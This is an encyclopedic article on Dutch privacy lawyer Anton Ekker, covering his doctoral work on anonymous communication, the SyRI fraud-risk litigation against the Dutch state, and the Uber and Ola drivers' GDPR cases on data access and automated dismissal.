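# Anton Ekker, the Dutch privacy lawyer in the SyRI and Uber algorithm cases

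## Ekker's career and the law his cases rest on

Anton Ekker is an Amsterdam privacy and AI lawyer. He represented the coalition whose lawsuit brought down the legislation behind SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) in February 2020. SyRI was a Dutch government system that linked personal data from several public bodies to flag people for possible benefit, allowance or tax fraud. He then represented Uber and Ola drivers who wanted to know how algorithms managed and dismissed them, and news reports quoted him as counsel in a collective action over Uber's pay algorithm, filed in September 2026. The cases matter because the rules he relied on are short and general, and a judge could not say what they require of a government or company that sorts people by computer until someone brought a dispute.

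### From anonymity research to legal practice

Ekker studied law at the University of Amsterdam from 1994 to 2001 and worked as a project researcher at its Institute for Information Law (IViR) from 2002 to 2005. He received his doctorate on 14 March 2006, with Egbert Dommering as supervisor, according to the University of Amsterdam's record *A.H. Ekker, 1976*.

The thesis, Ekker (2006), *Anoniem communiceren* ("Communicating anonymously"), argues that Dutch law should recognise a right to communicate without giving one's name. Much of it is history. Charles V banned anonymous publications in 1527, and the French penal code that came into force in 1811 required printers to name their authors. Printers and publishers did not gain a qualified privilege to withhold the name until the Dutch criminal code of 1886. Electronic communication changed the problem, because telephone and internet providers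 hold records that can identify their users. Ekker calls the result "information power", and he treats people's rights to see and correct their personal data, and to object to its use, as ways to curb it.

The most practical chapters concern identifying anonymous internet users. Claimants in the Netherlands could not sue an unknown person, so they first had to sue the provider for the name, and the user was not a party to that case. Ekker objected that people can contest a restriction of their rights only if they know about it. He drafted a new procedure that drew on American "John Doe" lawsuits, which he had studied during research stays at Georgetown and Berkeley. The claimant would petition a judge, the provider would forward the petition to the user, and the user could object through the provider without revealing their name. The judge would then weigh both sides' interests. Ekker wanted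 to end voluntary disclosure by providers because he thought private companies usually lack the expertise to balance fundamental rights.

Two of the book's concerns carry over most clearly to Ekker's later cases. One is with people who do not know what others hold on them. The other is that lawmakers grade data in advance as more or less sensitive, when the effect of disclosing a piece of data often depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. The introduction also lists the linking of databases to combat benefit fraud among the fields where anonymity raises legal questions, but Ekker then limits himself to communication.

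Ekker came to the subject through Lodewijk Asscher, who supervised his master's thesis and then asked him to take on the research project that grew into his doctorate. Together they edited *Verkeersgegevens een juridische en technische inventarisatie* (2003), a survey of traffic data, the records that show who contacted whom and when. Ekker's chapter, *Publiekrechtelijke bescherming van verkeersgegevens* (Ekker, 2003), covers how public law protects these records. Asscher later went into politics and, as Minister of Social Affairs and Employment, signed the decree with the detailed rules for SyRI, the *Besluit van 1 september 2014 tot wijziging van het Besluit SUWI* (Staatsblad, 2014). Ekker went on to challenge those rules in court, though the connection between the two men is probably a coincidence that reflects how small the field of Dutch information law is.

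He had moved into practice in 2005, at the Amsterdam firm SOLV. His work before SyRI included advice to help organisations that process data comply with the law. Van Duuren and Ekker (2013), in *5 aandachtspunten bij bouw patiëntportaal*, advised on the law of patient portals, the websites through which patients deal with a hospital or doctor. A portal had to satisfy the act on medical treatment contracts, the data protection act of the time, and professional and technical standards. If it used the citizen service number, it also had to satisfy an act on the use of that number in health care. In the cases that made Ekker known, he was instead on the side of the people whom the data describe.

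He now runs his own firm, which appears under the names Ekker Advocatuur, Ekker Legal and Ekker law. He specialises in the law of large-scale and complex data processing, according to re:publica's *Anton Ekker*, a speaker's biography from the 2022 Berlin conference on digital society. According to CPDP's *Anton Ekker*, an undated biography from a conference on computers, privacy and data protection, he is co-founder and chairman of the Dutch association of AI lawyers (VAI-A) and sits on the board of The Privacy Collective, a foundation that brings collective claims over privacy. He also belongs to the association of mass tort lawyers. The Dutch bar registers him under privacy law, so he must earn ten training points in that field every year.

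### Article 8 and the power to set statutes aside

To challenge the state, Ekker relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), which protects private and family life, home and correspondence. The article allows interference under certain conditions, which a court considers in order.

A court first asks whether a public authority has interfered with the right. Storing data about someone's private life normally counts as interference. The state must then point to a law that people can find, that lets them foresee roughly how it may affect them, and that contains safeguards against arbitrary use. The interference must also serve a legitimate aim listed in the article, such as the economic well-being of the country or the prevention of crime. A government that wants to stop benefit fraud can easily meet this last requirement.

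Most of the argument is usually about the remaining condition, that the interference be "necessary in a democratic society". The interference must answer a pressing social need, and the harm to the individual must be proportionate to the public benefit. Dutch courts also ask whether a less intrusive method would have worked. States have some discretion, so a claimant who shows only that the government could have chosen a better policy will lose.

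The European Court of Human Rights' 2008 decision in *S. and Marper v. United Kingdom* shows how necessity can decide a case. Police in England and Wales kept the fingerprints and DNA profiles of people suspected but not convicted of a crime. The judges accepted that the database helped to fight crime, but they found a violation because the power to keep the material was blanket and indiscriminate. It took no account of the seriousness of the suspected offence or the suspect's age. They added that a state which claims a pioneering role in a new technology bears a special responsibility for striking the right balance. This is an obvious remark to quote against a government that has built a new system for analysing its citizens' data.

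Claimants in the Netherlands have a particular reason to rely on the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR). The Dutch Constitution has its own privacy clause, but Article 120 forbids judges to test acts of parliament against the Constitution. Article 94, however, bars judges from applying a statutory rule where doing so would conflict with a treaty provision that is "binding on all persons", which in practice means a provision precise enough for a judge to apply directly. Article 8 ECHR, which protects private life, qualifies, so a Dutch judge can refuse to apply a statutory rule that conflicts with it.

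Ekker knew this area of law from his thesis. Its American chapters describe how the US Supreme Court repeatedly struck down identification requirements under the First Amendment, a power that Dutch judges lack under their own Constitution. Its Dutch chapters include an example of how the European Convention on Human Rights can protect rights instead. The Dutch Supreme Court was long reluctant to let journalists protect their sources, until the European Court of Human Rights took the opposite view in *Goodwin*, a British case, under the convention's article on free expression.

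In a ruling of this kind, the judge leaves the rule unapplied or declares that it has no binding force. The text stays in the statute book until the legislature removes it, so "striking down a law" overstates the effect. The government can appeal or write a new law for the same purpose with better safeguards. If the court ruled against the old law because it lacked safeguards, the judgment more or less shows what the new one needs.

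### Access, portability and automated decisions

Article 8 binds states, so a driver in dispute with a platform needs rules that bind companies directly. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, provides them. Three of its articles recur in Ekker's cases.

Article 15 gives people a right of access, which lets them ask an organisation whether it processes data about them and, if so, demand a copy, along with information such as why the data is processed and who receives it. The organisation normally has a month to answer. The person need not give a reason, and may well want the data for a dispute about pay or dismissal. An organisation may refuse a request that is manifestly unfounded or excessive, and the right to a copy must not harm the rights of others, which can include a passenger's privacy or a company's trade secrets.

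Article 20, on data portability, is narrower in scope but more useful for analysis. It entitles people to receive their data in a structured, machine-readable format and to pass them on to another organisation. A driver can analyse a thousand trips much more easily in a spreadsheet than on printed pages. The article covers only data that the person "provided" to the organisation, and only where a computer processes them on the basis of consent or a contract. European data protection authorities read "provided" to include what a service observes while someone uses it, such as location, but not what the organisation infers afterwards, such as a risk score or a customer profile.

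Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The processing may include profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. An organisation may still automate such decisions if a contract makes this necessary, a law permits it, or the person has explicitly consented. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least allow the person to have a human intervene, give their side, and contest the decision.

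An invented example shows which decisions count as solely automated. A housing company's software scores applications for flats, and every night it rejects all applicants with fewer than 60 points. Mila has 55 and gets a rejection e-mail that no employee has looked at. That decision is solely automated, and it affects her significantly because it denies her a home. In a second version, the software only places her file at the bottom of a pile. An employee reads it, rings her about a missing payslip, and has the authority to offer her the flat despite her score, as he sometimes does with others. That decision is not solely automated, although the score influenced it. If the employee just clicked "confirm" under each rejection without opening the file, the decision would again be solely automated. Human involvement has to be meaningful, so the reviewer must have real influence on the outcome.

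The distinction also determines how much an access request can yield. Under Article 15, an organisation that takes automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22 must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for the person. If a human really took the decision, that duty may not apply. Claimants want the information to find out how the company reached its decision, but they may first have to persuade a judge that no human had a real part in the decision, and the company holds the evidence on that point.

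The Court of Justice of the European Union has since eased the difficulty somewhat. In its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment, about a German credit agency, it held that producing a score can be an automated decision if a bank that receives the score relies heavily on it. In 2025, in a case about the Austrian branch of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, it held that the person concerned is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough. A company that claims that the information is a trade secret must show it to the court or the regulator, which then weighs the competing interests.

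Someone who gets no proper answer can complain to the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), or petition a district court to order the company to comply. In 2006, Ekker recommended a petition for his unmasking procedure because it is quicker and cheaper than a full action by summons.

### Suing for other people

The rights in Articles 15, 20 and 22 belong to individuals, so a case about them ordinarily needs a named person with a grievance. Article 3:305a of the Dutch Civil Code also allows a foundation or association to sue to protect the similar interests of other people, provided that its articles of association commit it to those interests. Interests are similar if a judge can deal with them together, without examining each person's circumstances. The organisation must first have tried to settle the matter by talking to the opponent, and the court can turn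 it away if it does not adequately safeguard the interests of the people it represents.

The members of the group need not sign up or even be identifiable. A foundation can ask the court to declare that the defendant is acting unlawfully or to order it to stop. Foundations could not claim damages until 2020, when a law known as the WAMCA lifted the bar. Before then, the procedure suited organisations that wanted to end a practice more than victims who wanted compensation.

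It suited a challenge to SyRI particularly well. Under the decree published in the Staatsblad, the ministry kept a register of people the system had flagged. Anyone could ask whether they were in it, but the ministry would not notify flagged people individually. People who did not know they had been flagged as a fraud risk were unlikely to go to court, but a foundation could object to the system as a whole without waiting for them to find out.

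## The SyRI case against the Dutch state

SyRI gave a legal basis to a practice that was about ten years old. In 2003 Dutch benefit agencies, municipalities, the tax administration, the police and other authorities agreed to form joint teams against fraud. In a 2005 project called Waterproof, investigators checked the living situation of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities by comparing records on them with water companies' consumption figures. The data protection authority criticised the project, and investigators moved such work into a closed environment they called the "black box", which they used until 2010.

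The amended act that authorised SyRI took effect in January 2014. No politician in either chamber voted against it, according to *The SyRI Victory* (Hendrickx and Wisman, 2020), although the data protection authority and the Council of State, which advises on bills, had both objected. Merel Hendrickx and Tijmen Wisman belonged to two of the organisations that later sued.

### How the system selected people

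According to The Hague District Court (2020), a SyRI project began when at least two authorities jointly applied to the Minister of Social Affairs and Employment. Municipalities, two benefit agencies, the tax administration, the immigration service and the ministry's own inspectorate could apply. The police and prosecutors could neither apply nor supply data. The applicants had to state the purpose and duration of the project, the data each would provide, and the risk model they wanted to use. A national steering group of interested authorities, the LSI, advised the minister, who announced the start of each project in the Government Gazette.

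The decree allowed 17 categories of data, including information on people's work, taxes, property, debts, housing, education, pensions, benefits, permits, fines and civic integration duties. For health insurance, the authorities could share only whether a person was insured.

The files went to the Inlichtingenbureau, a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities. It combined them, replaced names, addresses and citizen service numbers with codes, and kept a separate key that linked the codes to people. Software then scored the coded records against the risk model, which gave more points to rarer indicators. Records that scored at or above a preset cut-off became "potential hits". The Inlichtingenbureau used the key to restore their identities, sent them to the ministry and destroyed its own files within four weeks.

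Analysts at the inspectorate then examined the potential hits and decided which were worth investigating. For those, the minister issued a risk report to the authorities that had requested the project. Police and prosecutors could also receive a report if they asked for it and needed it for their statutory duties. The ministry kept reports in a register for up to two years. Within four weeks of completing the analysis, it had to destroy the data on people it had examined but not reported.

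A risk report meant only that someone deserved investigation, and no authority could impose a sanction based on the report alone. The criteria for flagging people were mostly secret. The government had given parliament a few examples of indicators, such as two benefit recipients who live together but are registered at different addresses, or a bank balance that grows steeply within a year. It did not disclose the model, the algorithm or the analysts' method.

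### The coalition

Wisman's Platform Bescherming Burgerrechten, a civil rights group, brought the case with the litigation project of the NJCM, the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists. They found allies in Privacy First, KDVP (a foundation that defends confidentiality in mental health care) and the Landelijke Cliëntenraad (a national council that represents benefit recipients). They also asked Tommy Wieringa and Maxim Februari, two well-known writers who had criticised SyRI, to join as claimants.

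In *Hi, I'm Anton Ekker and I won the first case*, a 2020 online question session, Ekker recalled that it took the organisations a lot of effort to unite. The Digital Freedom Fund, which supports litigation over digital rights, gave money. Ekker did not say which costs it covered. Hendrickx and Wisman thank the fund for its financing and its network of professionals, but they do not break down the financing either.

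The coalition first tried to talk to the ministry. Ekker had the impression that the officials did not understand the human rights problem. The coalition then filed a freedom of information request for the algorithm and its indicators. The state missed its legal deadlines and released little relevant information. The coalition served its summons on 27 March 2018.

Ekker and Douwe Linders of the law firm SOLV represented the claimants at the trial, according to Privacy First's *SyRI algorithm system banned after court ruling*. The judgment lists only Ekker as attorney, both for the coalition and for the trade union FNV.

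FNV, the largest Dutch union, joined the case in July 2018 after learning of it from the coalition's publicity campaign and a claimant's appearance on a popular talk show. This gave the lawyers an extra round of written argument, which, according to Hendrickx and Wisman, they used to address the GDPR, and automated decisions in particular.

The union also had active members in Rotterdam, where the authorities were using SyRI in two southern neighbourhoods, and it helped hand out leaflets and organise a residents' meeting there. In June 2019 the newspaper *de Volkskrant* reported that SyRI had not caught a single fraudster since its introduction. In July the mayor, Ahmed Aboutaleb, ended the city's use of the system because he doubted its legal basis.

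Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, heard about the case at a meeting of the Digital Freedom Fund in February 2019. That October he sent the court a brief, which is unusual in Dutch litigation. In a passage quoted by the American Society of International Law (ASIL), he wrote that SyRI posed "significant potential threats to human rights, in particular for the poorest in society". He objected mainly to where the government used SyRI, and the state confirmed at the hearing that it had applied the system only in what it called problem districts. Ekker thought the brief helped show the judges how important the case was.

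### A dragnet or a simple decision tree

The claimants described SyRI as a dragnet. They said the state was secretly linking the files of large groups of citizens who were not suspected of anything, and using deep learning and data mining to sort them into risk profiles. Ekker later summarised their most ambitious argument, which was that an untargeted instrument can never meet the requirement of proportionality. If the judges had accepted this, no safeguard could have made SyRI or any similar system lawful.

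They also argued that the state could prevent fraud by checking applications more strictly at the start, and that the SyRI projects had produced no results. With FNV, they argued that a risk report was an automated decision of the kind Article 22 GDPR restricts, because an analyst merely removing false positives did not count as meaningful human involvement.

According to the state, SyRI compared facts that the authorities already held and looked for contradictions, such as a person receiving social assistance as a single householder but a health care allowance as part of a married couple. The state said the software was a "simple decision tree" that did not learn by itself or predict whether anyone would commit an offence. An authority had to examine each discrepancy before taking a decision with legal consequences.

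The state's strongest point was the harm fraud does. It put social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at €500 million to €1 billion, and the claimants did not contest these sums. Taxpayers fund benefits out of solidarity, and the state argued that they will stop supporting the system if others abuse it. The state kept the risk model secret because people who knew the indicators could change their behaviour to avoid them.

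### The judgment of 5 February 2020

The judges first excluded three claimants. The Landelijke Cliëntenraad could not sue because it lacked legal personality, and the two writers had not shown any concrete connection between their own lives and the data in SyRI. The four remaining organisations could proceed on behalf of the people whose interests they promote.

Although the court ruled against the state, it accepted several of the state's arguments. It held that fighting fraud is a legitimate aim, that the government should use new technology for it, and that the scale of fraud created a pressing social need. It found that the claimants had not shown that stricter checks on applications would remove that need. The state also did not have to prove in advance that SyRI worked, so the news that it had caught nobody helped the claimants less in court than in public debate. The judges accepted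 the government's statements to parliament that SyRI did not use deep learning, though they noted that the legislation would allow it.

The state lost on proportionality. Article 8 ECHR required the legislation to contain enough safeguards to justify the intrusion into private life, and the court judged those safeguards by three principles from EU data protection law: transparency, purpose limitation and data minimisation. It also applied the European Court of Human Rights' remark in *S. and Marper* that states pioneering new technology bear a special responsibility, even though the Netherlands had not claimed to be a pioneer.

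The court gave the most weight to the lack of transparency. The legislation gave no information about which facts could justifiably point to a raised risk, how the model worked, or how the inspectorate validated it. The state had not explained these things to the judges either, so they could not check its description of the model as a simple decision tree. Nobody had to tell residents that SyRI had processed their data or produced a report on them. The court could not see how people could defend themselves against a report under these conditions. It added that people who had never been the subject of a report also had a reasonable claim to know what had happened to their data.

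The second weakness was that SyRI could use so much data without an independent check. The judges found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that would not qualify for SyRI. Each authority assessed only whether its own files were necessary for a project, and no independent body assessed the combination beforehand. The LSI could not provide this check because its advice was not binding and its members had an interest in catching fraudsters.

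The judges treated discrimination as a risk and did not find that SyRI had discriminated. They said using it in poor districts was not always unlawful. But SyRI used so much data that it might unintentionally link fraud to low income or an immigrant background. Because the model was secret, nobody could verify that the state had prevented this. The inspectorate's analysts checked for false positives, but the court considered this insufficient because their method was also secret.

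The court only partly answered the claimants' argument under Article 22 GDPR. It held that a risk report has no legal effect but does significantly affect the person it concerns, even if no investigation follows, and it treated this effect as one more reason why the intrusion was serious. It did not decide whether the report was a solely automated decision, because it did not need to know this to apply Article 8. This left open how much a human must contribute before a decision stops being solely automated, a question that remained for Ekker's later cases.

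In *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2021), Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius call it "a tad strange" that the court used the GDPR to interpret a human rights treaty when it could have applied the GDPR directly. They suggest that the judges may have followed the claimants, who had put Article 8 of that treaty first, or may have wanted to avoid a dispute about the GDPR's scope, which excludes police investigations. They see no major problem with the result.

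The court declared that the two parts of the legislation specific to SyRI, section 65 of the act and chapter 5a of the decree, had no binding effect for the four organisations and the people they represent. It ordered the state to pay €3,250.51 in costs and refused everything else:

- The claimants wanted the risk models from two projects. The court pointed them to the administrative courts, and held that the state did not have to disclose a model just because the legislation was unlawful.
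- They wanted the state to destroy all personal data it had collected for SyRI. The court found this claim too general, and too dependent on individual circumstances for a collective action.
- They wanted a ruling that the tax administration had broken its duty of confidentiality. They had not sufficiently substantiated this for partnerships outside SyRI, and for SyRI itself they no longer had a separate interest in a ruling.
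- They wanted a ruling that the Inlichtingenbureau had acted unlawfully because it had no proper processing agreement. This failed for similar reasons.

The state did not appeal. Tamara van Ark, the State Secretary for Social Affairs and Employment, announced this on 23 April 2020, adding that she wanted to explore the further use of risk models in social security.

### Ekker on predicting fraud

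In the online session later that year, Ekker said that the judges had probably struggled with the technical side of SyRI, partly because the state had told them so little, and that this "probably worked in our favor". The judgment largely supports him, since the court repeatedly mentioned what it could not verify. But the state could probably not have saved SyRI by showing the model to the judges in confidence, because residents would still have been uninformed and the authorities would still have decided for themselves whether their own data was necessary.

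Ekker doubted that governments can predict fraud well from their own records. Good predictions require reliable data and strong indicators, he said, and government databases are often unreliable: "Garbage in = garbage out." He also worried about an echo chamber. Investigators who search only poor districts will find fraud only there, which seems to confirm that they were right to search there. He thought choosing citizens at random would solve this. Random selection would at least correct the choice of neighbourhood, but an indicator that works against immigrants would still do so in a random sample.

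Ekker considered even a small error rate harmful because, he said, wrong outcomes in 2% of cases already affect a large number of people. Suppose a town has 50,000 residents, 500 of whom commit fraud, and a system misjudges 2% of the fraudsters and 2% of the honest residents. It catches 490 fraudsters but also flags 990 of the 49,500 honest residents, so about two-thirds of the people it flags have done nothing wrong.

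But the figure can also mean that 2% of the *flags* are wrong, so the same 490 correct flags come with only 10 mistaken ones. Ekker did not say whether he meant this reading or the one in which 990 innocent people are flagged. He also did not define "outcome". A mistaken flag that an analyst discards a week later is an intrusion, but someone whose benefit is stopped by mistake may lose their home. The 2% was a hypothetical number, not a measurement of SyRI.

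Ekker concluded from the possible harm that human involvement in government decisions about fraud should perhaps be mandatory. Another participant suggested that defenders of SyRI would say the existing methods, which rely on people, predict fraud even less accurately. Ekker answered that one can talk to a human being, while algorithms could not yet explain their reasoning. This is a good reason to involve a human, but it does not answer the point about accuracy. SyRI also shows that human involvement is not enough, because analysts reviewed every potential hit, but the people under review did not know this and so could not talk to them.

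### What the government could still do

Some authorities reacted quickly to the judgment. Hendrickx and Wisman, who called the ruling a landslide victory, reported in April 2020 that the employment agency had begun to review its fraud systems and that many municipal councils had questioned local systems that resembled SyRI.

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius are more reserved. They consider the judgment an important reminder that fraud detection must respect privacy, but think its immediate effects are limited because the court tied its reasoning so closely to SyRI's circumstances. In a shorter piece for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, they add that a court might approve a similar system if the government made it more transparent.

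The judgment supports them. The judges said that risk profiles do not in themselves violate Article 8, and cited earlier cases in which courts had allowed authorities to compare limited data using objective criteria. They also left in force section 64 of the act, which lets authorities form partnerships against fraud and exchange data without SyRI. So Ekker's argument that an untargeted instrument can never be proportionate did not prevail. Neighbourhood investigations did not end either. A privacy assessment published by Rijksoverheid (2022), the Dutch central government, concerns a project in which members of the LSI would again exchange and compare personal data.

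On 24 April 2020, the day after van Ark's announcement, the government submitted a bill for a broader law, the Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (WGS), or Data Processing by Partnerships Act (Tweede Kamer, *Wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden*, 2023). Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021), in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, called it "arguably more draconian" than the SyRI legislation. FNV and the Landelijke Cliëntenraad, both involved in the SyRI case, also opposed it. According to Computable, a Dutch technology magazine, they feared a repeat of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, and the AP objected to several drafts.

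That criticism applies more to the early bill than to the final law. According to Privacy-Web's *Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (Wgs) deel 1*, the government amended the bill substantially, and the Council of State concluded in a supplementary opinion that the changes largely met the requirements. The Senate passed the bill on 18 June 2024. A second act, Staatsblad's *Wet van 26 juni 2024 tot wijziging van de Wet gegevensverwerking* (2024), gave parliament a say whenever the government wants to add partnerships.

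The WGS took effect on 1 March 2025. It covers four existing partnerships that deal with organised crime, money laundering, criminal assets, and people with complex care and safety problems, according to Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). The LSI is not one of them, so the law does not simply revive SyRI. It also addresses one of the defects that decided the SyRI case because, according to Computable, people receive a notice when the partners exchange their data. The SyRI judgment cannot settle whether the new law's safeguards are sufficient, because a court would have to weigh them against that law's own purposes and data. The WGS still applied to the same four partnerships when the government sent parliament a review of its introduction on 20 November 2026, with a letter reproduced in 1848.nl's *Invoeringstoets Wet gegevensverwerkingen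 door samenwerkingsverbanden (Wgs)* (2026).

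## The Uber and Ola drivers' cases on data access and dismissal by algorithm

Ekker's work for drivers grew out of the SyRI case. After the judgment, the Digital Freedom Fund invited him to a brainstorming session, where he briefly met James Farrar. Farrar had founded Worker Info Exchange (WIE), a non-profit that helps platform workers obtain their data, and led the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU) in Britain. Farrar later rang Ekker to ask whether British drivers could make a simple access request in the Netherlands, as Ekker recalled in *The legal battle for Uber drivers' data rights*, a 2022 interview in Brave New Europe.

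Drivers living abroad could sue Uber and its smaller Indian rival Ola in the Netherlands because both companies controlled their drivers' data from there. The GDPR covers a company established in the EU even if the people whose data it handles live elsewhere, and those people can sue in the country where the company is established.

The drivers wanted the data mainly for a dispute about employment. Uber maintained that they were self-employed, while Farrar and his colleague Yaseen Aslam argued that they were workers with a right to the minimum wage and paid holidays. The two men won in the UK Supreme Court in February 2021. Records of how an app rates and penalises drivers could help show that the company manages them as an employer would. "They need to know everything Uber knows about them," Ekker told the Dutch broadcaster NOS, according to DutchNews.nl (2020). Drivers also needed the records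 to calculate unpaid wages, and WIE wanted to compare many drivers' data to strengthen their position in collective bargaining.

Ekker said in the interview that the cases were "nothing more than subject access requests" and had become huge only because the companies resisted so much, which is true of two of the four cases he brought in Amsterdam. In the other two, drivers contested the loss of their accounts, and the judges had to apply Article 22 GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions and had hardly any case law.

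### Access to data at Uber

Four British drivers started the first case in July 2020. Their union alleged that Uber kept secret profiles of drivers, with electronic tags for late arrivals, cancelled trips, "inappropriate behaviour" and attitude, DutchNews.nl reported. The drivers asked for the kinds of data mentioned in Uber's guidance notes, including GPS records, performance indicators, individual ratings and upfront pricing. They also wanted Uber to provide the files in a form they could pass to WIE and to explain its automated decisions.

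Uber replied that it had answered the drivers' earlier requests and had heard nothing more from them until the lawsuit. It also disputed how much data the right to portability covers.

On 11 March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Uber to disclose the ratings for individual trips without identifying the passengers, according to ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*. Uber could blur the places where trips began and ended.

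The drivers did not get an explanation of the system that matches them with passengers. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) explain in *The Ola & Uber judgments* that the court held the drivers had not adequately argued that matching had legal or similarly significant effects on them. This left room for a better-argued claim, since a system that distributes work has some effect on what people earn.

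### Access to data at Ola

Three drivers brought the second case, against Ola. They had asked the company for their data in the summer of 2020 and received some files and documents, but many categories listed in Ola's privacy statement were missing. They asked the court to order full access, with the data in a spreadsheet format and a €2,000 penalty for each day of delay. The court ruled on the same day as in the Uber case, and UK Human Rights Blog's *The providers of ‘Ride Hailing apps’ and their drivers* summarises the judgment.

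Ola mainly argued that the drivers were abusing their rights because they wanted evidence for employment disputes. It also argued that the right to data portability exists to help people switch to another service. The court rejected both arguments. It held that the drivers' wish to check their data was sufficient, even if they also had another use for it, and that the GDPR does not limit portability to people who want to switch providers.

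Ola had to disclose anonymised ratings and the personal data used for a "fraud probability score" and for an earnings profile that influenced how the app allocated work. The court refused the demand for all remaining personal data as too general, and Ola did not have to change the format of its files, according to Eurofound's *District Court of Amsterdam Ola does not need to provide further information*.

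The drivers' most important success concerned deductions from pay. When Ola's system judged a trip invalid, it imposed a penalty or deduction, and according to Ola's description, no human took part beforehand. Because the deduction affected a driver's rights under the contract with Ola, the court considered it significant enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. The court therefore ordered Ola to explain the main criteria and their role in the decision, so drivers could check whether it was correct and lawful. Gellert and colleagues believed that no court in Europe had previously ordered such an explanation under the GDPR.

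The court did not extend this reasoning to the systems Ola used to build earnings profiles, detect irregularities and allocate trips. It accepted that these systems influenced drivers but held that the drivers had not proved a significant effect. Ola therefore had to explain a deduction for a single trip but not the system that decided which trips a driver was offered. Ekker made this inconsistency a main point of the appeal.

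### Deactivation for alleged fraud

The third case began in October 2020. Uber had closed the accounts of three British drivers and one from Lisbon, accusing them of fraud. Its systems had linked one driver to irregular trips, and Uber accused another of installing software to manipulate the driver app, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). The drivers argued that a computer had in effect dismissed them and demanded to know how it had reached the decision.

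Uber answered that its software only signalled possible fraud. According to WageIndicator's case summary, *March 2021*, an operational risk team then examined the signal, and Uber deactivated a driver only if two employees agreed.

In its third judgment of 11 March 2021, the court accepted this account because the drivers had not contested it, and under Dutch civil procedure a judge treats an uncontested statement as proven. The court therefore found that the decisions were not solely automated and that Uber did not have to explain the logic of its software. Uber did have to give two of the drivers the personal data on which it had based the accusation.

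According to Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers*, WIE and the union objected that drivers first had to prove that a decision was automated before they could demand an explanation. The complaint was partly fair, since only Uber knew what its employees in the risk team did. But the drivers could at least have disputed Uber's description, as they later did on appeal.

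### The default judgment on facial recognition

Drivers had already won the fourth case on 24 February 2021, although the judgment became public only on 14 April. Ekker said the case concerned Uber's real-time identification checks, in which facial recognition software compares a driver's selfie with the photo on file. Uber did not appear in court. The judge annulled the deactivations because they were solely automated decisions and ordered Uber to restore the accounts within a week. Uber also had to pay more than €100,000 in compensation and €5,000 for each day of delay, according to Brave New Europe's *In a landmark case, an Amsterdam court overturns the automated firing*.

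Accounts differ on how many drivers were involved in the case. Press reports from April 2021 all give six, while Ekker mentioned four in his interview a year later. Six is more likely, since four is the number in the fraud case and the two cases are easy to confuse. UK Human Rights Blog in fact attributes the default judgment to the three British drivers and the driver from Lisbon. The passages it quotes from the judgment concern alleged fraud and other alleged breaches of Uber's terms, and do not mention facial recognition. This fits Ekker's description, because Uber could treat a failed photo check as a sign that someone else was using the account.

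ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021) reported that an Uber spokesperson called the judgment "automatic and not considered" and said the company had not known about the case. Ekker said he was "a bit puzzled". He replied that bailiffs had served both the summons and the judgment at Uber's Amsterdam headquarters, and that he had warned the company before he sued.

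Uber said it would ask the court to set the judgment aside, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber ordered to reinstate six drivers fired by automated process*. The outcome of that challenge is unclear. In 2022 Ekker described the case as a win and said that the drivers had received compensation. He thought the amount set a new standard under the GDPR. That seems too strong, because Uber had not contested the sum or the claim that the decisions were automated, and a Dutch judge normally grants an undefended claim unless it looks unlawful or unfounded.

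### Why Uber's human review failed on appeal

The drivers appealed in the other three cases, and the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on all three on 4 April 2023. Its most important finding was about the risk team.

Uber said that software called ERAF applied dozens of rules to detect possible fraud, and that two members of a team in Kraków then decided what to do. Internal protocols required them to examine facts besides the software's signal, according to *Uber judgment*, an analysis by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati.

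This time the drivers disputed that the review was meaningful, and the court wanted to know what the employees had done. Uber did not explain how they had influenced the decisions about three of the four drivers. These three had received messages that did not say what they had done wrong, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted them or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the team had talked to a temporarily blocked driver before deciding whether to make the block permanent. The court concluded that Uber had not shown the review to be much more than "a purely symbolic act", in the translation by Fountain Court Chambers, whose barrister Jacob Turner had advised Ekker on foreign and international law.

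The remaining driver lost. Uber had told this driver what the alleged misconduct was, and said an employee had held a personal interview before the deactivation. The driver did not dispute this, so the court found it plausible that a human had really been involved.

An interview is good evidence of human involvement, but probably not the only kind. A reviewer who never speaks to drivers can still have real influence, and Uber might have helped its case with figures on how often the team had cleared drivers whom the software flagged. The appeal shows that the number of people who approve a decision matters less than whether the company can prove they might have decided otherwise. In 2021, Gellert and colleagues had called the case "clear-cut" because a whole team took the decisions.

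### Trade secrets and the duty to explain

Uber and Ola also argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Uber said that fraudsters could learn to avoid detection and competitors could benefit from the information. The Dutch government had made a similar argument for keeping SyRI's risk model secret.

The court answered that the GDPR's exception for the rights of others limits the right to a *copy* of personal data and does not cover information about automated decisions. Dutch law has its own exception, but it covers only refusals that are necessary and proportionate. A company that withholds everything fails that test, because it could protect its secrets while still disclosing part of the information.

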